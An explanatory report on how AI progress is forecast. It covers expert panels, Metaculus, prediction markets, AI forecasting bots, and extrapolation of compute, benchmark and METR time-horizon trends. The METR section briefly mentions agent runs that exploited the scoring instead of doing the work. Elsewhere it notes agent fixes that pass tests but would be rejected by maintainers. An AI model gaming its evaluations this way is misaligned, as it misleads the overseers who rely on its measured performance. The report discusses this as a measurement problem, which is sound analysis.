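### Questions that are slow or impossible to score

Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately when their rewards depended on a proper scoring rule. But forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, which will take decades for many of LEAP's questions. For example, in wave 10, from June to July 2026, the median expert predicted that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

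Conditional forecasts like these are also hard to check, even for nearer dates. In wave 9 the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these conditions will come true, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. A world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as how much people do online, so the $24 billion difference doesn't isolate the harm that faster progress would cause.

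Questions with precise rules sometimes resolve in ways that surprise readers. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute also left a question about AI in schools out of its analysis because panelists had badly misunderstood it.

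Panelists' written reasons can show disagreements that a median forecast hides. In wave 4, panelists with similar forecasts for the value of AI companies gave different reasons, with some describing a financial bubble and others expecting AI agents to bring in much more revenue. But most readers see only the summary. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's short account of wave 5 gave a very different impression from the full report on how soon AI would beat the best human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

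Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away to get faster feedback, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These records would show within a few years whether the experts' advantage on AI in the XPT was real. The organizers would need to ask about very different aspects of AI, because one unexpectedly good model could otherwise decide most of the questions.

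## Open platforms, markets and AI forecasters

LEAP's organizers choose who takes part, but anyone can open a Metaculus account and answer a question. Users can also change their answers the same day, so forecasts on open platforms reflect news sooner than panel forecasts do.

### From many forecasts to one number

Metaculus publishes a combined forecast for each question, called the community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, it is the median of the individual probabilities, with more weight on recent ones, as Ben Wilson of Metaculus explains in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Suppose three people answered 10%, 20% and 30% last year, and two others answered 60% and 70% this week. The plain median is 30%. If a new answer counts three times as much as an old one, the weighted median is 60%. For a quantity or a date, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves, much as Grace's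 team does with survey answers, but gives recent forecasts more weight.

Few individuals do better than this combined forecast. It has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of entering probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose Carla thinks the event is 60% likely and will pay up to 55 cents for the contract, while Dev thinks it is 40% likely and will sell for 45 cents or more. If they agree on 50 cents, each puts in 50 cents, and whoever is right takes the dollar. Observers read the latest price as a 50% chance that the event will happen. A trader with more money can move the price further, which helps accuracy only if the people who bet the most tend to know the most.

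Where traders are few, a program often acts as the other side of every trade. Under a widely used rule from the economist Robin Hanson, the price of a Yes share after the program has sold $y$ Yes shares and $n$ No shares is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-n)/b}},$$

where a larger $b$ makes the price move more slowly. With $b = 100$ and a starting price of 50 cents, buying 50 Yes shares costs $28.09 and raises the price to 62 cents. If the event happens, the buyer makes $21.91, which is exactly $100\ln(0.622/0.5)$. The rule pays traders for improving the market's log score.

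### Tied-up money

A bet on a distant event locks up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in twenty years if AGI exists by then, and safe bonds yield 4% a year. A dollar in bonds would grow to $1.04^{20}$, or $2.19. A trader who is sure that the chance of AGI is 60% should therefore pay no more than

$$\frac{0.60}{2.19} \approx 27 \text{ cents}$$

for Yes, and no more than $0.40/2.19$, or 18 cents, for No. Buying No for 18 cents means that Yes costs 82 cents. At any price between 27 and 82 cents, this trader does better with bonds and stays out of the market, so the price can remain far from 60 cents without attracting anyone to correct it.

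Tying up traders' money for years distorts the prices of unlikely events most. If an event has a 2% chance and a Yes contract costs 10 cents, a trader can buy No for 90 cents and expect 98 cents back on average. That 9% return is attractive over one year but amounts to only 0.4% a year over twenty. An exchange can reduce the distortion by paying interest on the money it holds. Markets on whether something will happen by a deadline still have a second problem, because Yes bettors collect as soon as it happens, while No bettors must wait until the deadline.

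Manifold's traders bet play money, so they give up no bond interest on a long-running question, but they do tie up play money they could bet on questions that resolve sooner. A copy of Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. The Metaculus median is April 2030, but the two groups may disagree by less than six years, because Manifold's expected date is a mean, and a small chance of AGI in 2080 or 2100 moves a mean much more than a median.

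### The AI Progress Tournament

Despite the prizes, Metaculus forecasters were not especially accurate in the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto found an average log score of 0.701 on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities and dates on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts did better. If the scores use natural logarithms, forecasts typically gave the true value about twice as much probability as an even spread would have in the tournament, and almost nine times as much across the site.

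Part of the difference may come from how the questions were written. It is easy to score well on a question that allows a range from 0 to 1,000 for a number that everyone expects to be near 50. But a separate Metaculus analysis of 152 AI questions, which Prieto cites, also found that forecasts were more accurate than chance and less accurate than the site's average.

The tournament forecasts did not lean high or low overall, but they did within categories. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

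Prieto doubts that all of these quantities measure AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers counted over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

The forecasts that proved too high were often far too high. Outcomes fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, although calibrated forecasts would put four times as many outcomes in the second range. Questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts, perhaps because every question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters. Accuracy also did not fall as the horizon grew from under a year to about two years.

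An earlier Metaculus series on AI, answered by a hand-picked mix of leading forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.766. This suggests that accuracy depends on who answers, but only 11 of the series' questions about quantities and dates had resolved.

### The AGI median since 2020

Metaculus's best-known AI forecast is of when the first general AI system will be devised, a question Matthew Barnett posted in August 2020. The median forecast that year was about 2070. It had moved to mid-2057 by 2022 and to October 2031 by 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later values come from Metaculus, and the latest is from early December 2026, when about 1,900 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

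| When | Median date for general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 |

The median moved about 40 years closer in roughly three years, and most of that change happened in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since then it has moved back and forth within a range of a few years. In February 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038, so the median's later move to 2033 and back stayed well within the forecasters' stated uncertainty.

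The 2070 and 2031 forecasts can't be scored until AGI arrives, but at least one of them must be wrong by at least 19 years. The 2020 forecasters may still have reasoned well, since a real surprise should change people's minds. The membership also changed, and people who joined after ChatGPT's release may have expected AGI sooner from the start.

The median can also move later when little has happened. For the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was February 2027 in an earlier copy of the page and October 2027 in late October 2025. Forecasters who expect an event soon have to keep postponing their predicted date until it happens.

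### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys expected it. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

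| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
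| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were mostly accurate, and the one for FrontierMath missed by less than a point. The RE-Bench median was close partly by luck, because the outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two rival models might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible, which is about 1.82.

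On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents reasoned that scores tend to rise quickly to the ceiling once they pass the halfway mark. The scores stopped short of the ceiling, and Epoch AI has no firm explanation. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others thought the test was hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend.

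The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the group was unusually optimistic. About two-fifths of the shortfall came from the survey's starting value, which used an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. The combined rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The rest of the shortfall was forecasting error, as revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year.

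The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. The largest error was on weapons, where many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

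People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI concludes that the group predicted benchmark results more accurately than real-world effects, and suspects this is partly because there was less good data on those effects to extrapolate from.

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters could predict benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The final results won't be known until the year ends, but progress has already exceeded some forecasts for 2026, including LEAP superforecasters' forecast of AI company revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey, predicted early in 2026 that by December AI would complete half of software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. Her forecast already allowed for some acceleration, since the long-run trend pointed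 to less than 20 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### Share prices, investment and interest rates

Some analysts also try to infer investors' expectations about AI from market prices. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each and raised over $93 billion, according to a company statement quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The buyers evidently expected large profits, but it is impossible to tell from the price alone whether they were nearly certain of a successful software business or saw a small chance of something much bigger.

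Company spending is just as ambiguous. A firm that sees a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion from AGI can justify spending up to $200 billion on data centers while believing that AGI will probably not arrive.

Interest rates seem more promising because they depend on the whole economy. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g.$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With $\rho = 1\%$, $\theta = 1$ and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives a rate of 21%. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest.

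In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI in the next few decades. That year, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2031.

Low interest rates are weak evidence that explosive growth will not happen. The inference depends on how people would react if they expected such growth. Someone who expects machines to take over paid work might save more, to own shares when wages disappear, and that would push rates down. Rates also respond to central banks and government debt. And bond traders may never have considered the question seriously, in which case low rates show only that they were not expecting explosive growth.

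### ForecastBench

Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI systems as forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives language models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as whether a swimming record will still stand in a month, and half come from Metaculus, Manifold and two other platforms. The events have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorized the answers.

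Because the superforecasters answered in July 2024 and newer models answer different questions, the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty and compares the groups indirectly, through models that came in between. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

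*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap had shrunk to 0.017 by early 2026 and that the extrapolated date had not moved. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear gap but do not prove that the two are equal. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 human forecasts age.

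The straight-line extrapolation did well here, missing by about four months if the July finding holds. Human forecasters mostly expected a longer wait. Good Judgment reports that LEAP panelists' median dates for AI beating the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for AI becoming better than humans at Metaculus forecasts was January 2031. AI reaching parity is not yet a clear win, so none of these forecasts has been proven wrong, but most now look too late.

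Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that the July result shows parity. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the point is sound, since experiments in the IARPA tournament found that teams forecast more accurately than individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's first announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model.

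A more serious problem is that models can copy the market price. On platform questions, they see the price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had been shown and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own simple models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Those models had no access to news, so the figures understate what the best systems can do, but a good score on these questions can depend heavily on the price set by human traders.

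### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by testing people and automated forecasters, or bots, on the same new questions. Ten professionals with strong records on the site have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as Yes, the bots' score is

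$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right).$$

The bots' average score against the professionals was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bots' score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports a summer score of −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In July, before Wilson published the spring result on 2 September, Good Judgment was still citing the professionals' large lead in the earlier contests.

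People stayed ahead of bots for longer in the individual rankings. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, much worse than a team of the best ten.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, bots have done better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Luck can greatly affect rankings based on about fifty questions, so the Cup results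 don't contradict the professionals' slight lead as a team. All the 2026 results are consistent with rough equality.

### AI forecasts about AI

Bots can answer hundreds of narrow questions about AI every week at low cost, which could build a scored record much faster than a human panel can. The Metaculus contests already include such questions, for example whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. But these questions resolve within months, and the overall scores mix them with questions about gasoline prices and elections. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, but their accuracy on AI questions was very different, so a bot that matches professionals overall may still be worse, or better, on AI.

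The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots include the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible for most world events, but people who leaned toward the status quo have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The bots are also likely to make similar errors to one another. In a survey of bot makers outside Metaculus, the ten most successful respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. If those models misjudge the pace of AI, most of the best bots probably will too.

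Neither bots nor people have resolved cases to learn from when they forecast the date of AGI. A bot can also find the Metaculus median with one search. If it then answers 2030 to match that median, its answer adds almost no information to the human forecasts.

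## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters of AGI have no past cases to learn from, but they have years of measurements of the resources that go into AI systems and of the systems' capabilities. Anyone can repeat the calculation that extends these trends into the future, and in the XPT individual forecasters did no better than a simple trend extrapolation. The method still depends on judgment, because the analyst has to decide what to measure, which scale to plot it on and how many years of data to include.

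### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the largest models, it has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, which gives a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they will be 1,024 times as large in five years. If the price of an operation also falls by 30% a year, the cost of the largest run will rise from $1 billion to about $172 billion over that period. Extrapolating the trend therefore assumes that somebody will pay this much and that enough chips and electricity will be available. In a tournament that began in 2019, Metaculus forecasters overestimated growth in computing power.

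Compute shows how much work went into training a model but not how well the model learned. Developers measure learning by the loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log score used to grade forecasters, with the sign reversed. A scaling law relates loss $L$ to compute $C$:

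$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate $E$, $a$ and $b$ from small training runs, then calculate the loss of a much larger model before training it. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above $E$. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller improvements.

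OpenAI's chief scientist considers loss the key to understanding AI progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). His counterpart at Anthropic agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But Kaplan cautions that loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.

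*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perfect forecast of o3's pretraining loss would not have predicted that 22-point gain. Even within pretraining, no formula converts a loss into a list of abilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

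### Benchmark scores and log-odds

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. When a model can solve only the easiest few tasks, a moderate improvement adds little to its score. In the middle of the range, the same improvement brings many more tasks within reach. Gains slow again near the top because only the hardest tasks are left, and the score can't exceed 100%.

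Converting the score $p$ to log-odds straightens this curve:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A move from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 on this scale and a move from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, so the two are about equally large. Todd overlooked this in his LEAP forecasts. The choice of scale makes an enormous difference within a few years, as in this example of a benchmark on which the best score rises from 2% to 4% in a year:

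| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points each year | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Doubling each year | 2% | 4% | 8% | 32% | 128% |
| Same change in log-odds each year | 2% | 4% | 8% | 26% | 60% |

Log-odds are still noisy when a test has few problems. On a test with 15 problems, such as the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, going from one solved problem to two raises the log-odds by 0.77, more than a year's progress in the table. The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, scores will stall near 90% while the extrapolated line keeps rising.

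The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea to combine many benchmarks. In simplified form, the log-odds of model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ are $k_j(A_i - D_j)$, where $A_i$ is the model's ability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k_j$ describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can continue after the old one saturates. But its units come from the statistical model, so ten points at the top of the scale need not represent the same improvement as ten points at the bottom.

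### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in a unit with a more obvious meaning, the time a task takes a human expert. It measures how long tasks can get before an AI agent starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for its set of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

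METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Then it runs the AI agent six times on each task and checks for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time $t$, which amounts to

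$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{k}}.$$

The agent's 50% time horizon is $h_{50}$, and $k$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. For example, if $h_{50}$ is 10 hours and $k$ is 0.86, the agent should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate at a given horizon is an average, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so the horizon compares AI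 with a new hire rather than an experienced colleague.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The forecast is then

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d},$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon now, $t$ is the time from now and $d$ is the doubling time. Over the long run, $d$ has been about seven months.

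### Forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP asked its panel in April 2026 for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months remained. With a seven-month doubling time, the formula gives

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours},$$

and with a four-month doubling time it gives 6.4 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, their median is what the long-run trend implied.

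On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The seven-month trend would have reached that value at the end of November and the four-month trend in late August. The horizon rises in jumps when new models appear, and METR needs at least a week or two to measure each one, so the value on any given day is somewhat out of date. The new result therefore doesn't mean that the horizon doubled in 18 days. Still, almost all the growth that the forecasters expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

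The panel also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts' year-end forecast follows this long-run trend, but their 2030 date implies that growth would slow sharply after 2026. Some may have expected a slowdown, while others may not have checked that their two answers were consistent.

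In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by December, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She based this on Claude Opus 4.5, the best measured model at the time, which had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but she revised her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, partly because Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

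The formula shows how much depends on the doubling time in both forecasts:

| Doubling time | LEAP: 80% horizon at end of 2026, from 1.5 hours in April | Cotra: 50% horizon at end of 2026, from 5 hours in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.5 hours | 64 hours |

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found this rate for recent models and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it equals Cotra's 80th percentile with six weeks of the year left. Her median was too low, but her range was wide enough to make the forecast reasonable.

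The LEAP forecast was probably much too low. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 8 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts ECI scores into horizons and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the panel's median.

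### Wide error bars at long horizons

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. The interval was wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. A logistic curve is well determined when a model fails on many of the longer tasks, but if the model solves most of them, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% lies near or beyond the end of the data.

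Human completion times are also less reliable for the long tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a version of the task set with 31 long tasks, but it had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, and their human times were again mostly estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measurement is becoming harder in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

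In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date of a milestone by about eight months at the long-run rate and four at the recent one. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

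In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time are equally difficult for AI. He reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in horizons while models passed through the easier range therefore required little improvement in ability. But GPT-5 was already well above 30 minutes in August 2025, so this range cannot explain the faster growth since then.

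### The choice of starting date

Fitting the trend to all the data gives a longer doubling time than fitting it only to recent models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

Fitting a trend to a long period averages out the luck of individual releases but includes years in which companies trained models differently. A short period reflects current methods, but one or two unusual models can determine the slope. Starting the line where growth seems to pick up assumes that the trend changed there. A better fit alone is poor evidence of such a change, because a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one.

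Expectations of a faster trend have not always been correct. Before GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, which was faster growth than before but not the large jump those arguments suggested.

### Saturation, contamination and training for the test

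Saturation is the easiest of these problems to foresee. When a benchmark saturates, researchers can write harder tasks, but the new test measures something slightly different, so the analyst has to join two trends.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A model that can solve 40% of a benchmark's problems unaided, but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them, will score 52%. In log-odds, that is a gain of 0.49, more than half of the yearly progress in the rising-benchmark example. Constant leakage would do limited damage to a trend, but if each new model has seen more of the answers, the measured slope will be too steep. METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires companies that run certain models not to retain the data. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it holds out of training.

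Developers can also raise scores honestly by training on tasks that resemble the test. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks tend to use such tasks. Progress on benchmarks may therefore outpace progress on other work. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed AI agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected roughly half.

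METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

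Naam's comparison gives the largest gap. Using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their own work, he found 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap may come from assignments that nobody could complete as written, which METR's carefully specified tasks exclude. The benchmark horizons were also converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly. Neither problem seems likely to explain a factor of 30.

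For forecasting, whether the gap grows matters more than how large it is. METR has found similar exponential growth in other subjects, at different levels. If real work followed the same pattern, a forecaster could subtract a fixed number of doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at the recent rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the pattern continues, a fixed correction won't work.

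### Faster progress since 2024

The change in METR's doubling time is part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, starting at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, so the data can't show which change caused the acceleration.

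The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other measures reflects what companies chose to train for, and could change if their priorities do.

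The best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held the lead. Anthropic's scores began rising faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the best score would have seen just one of these two changes.

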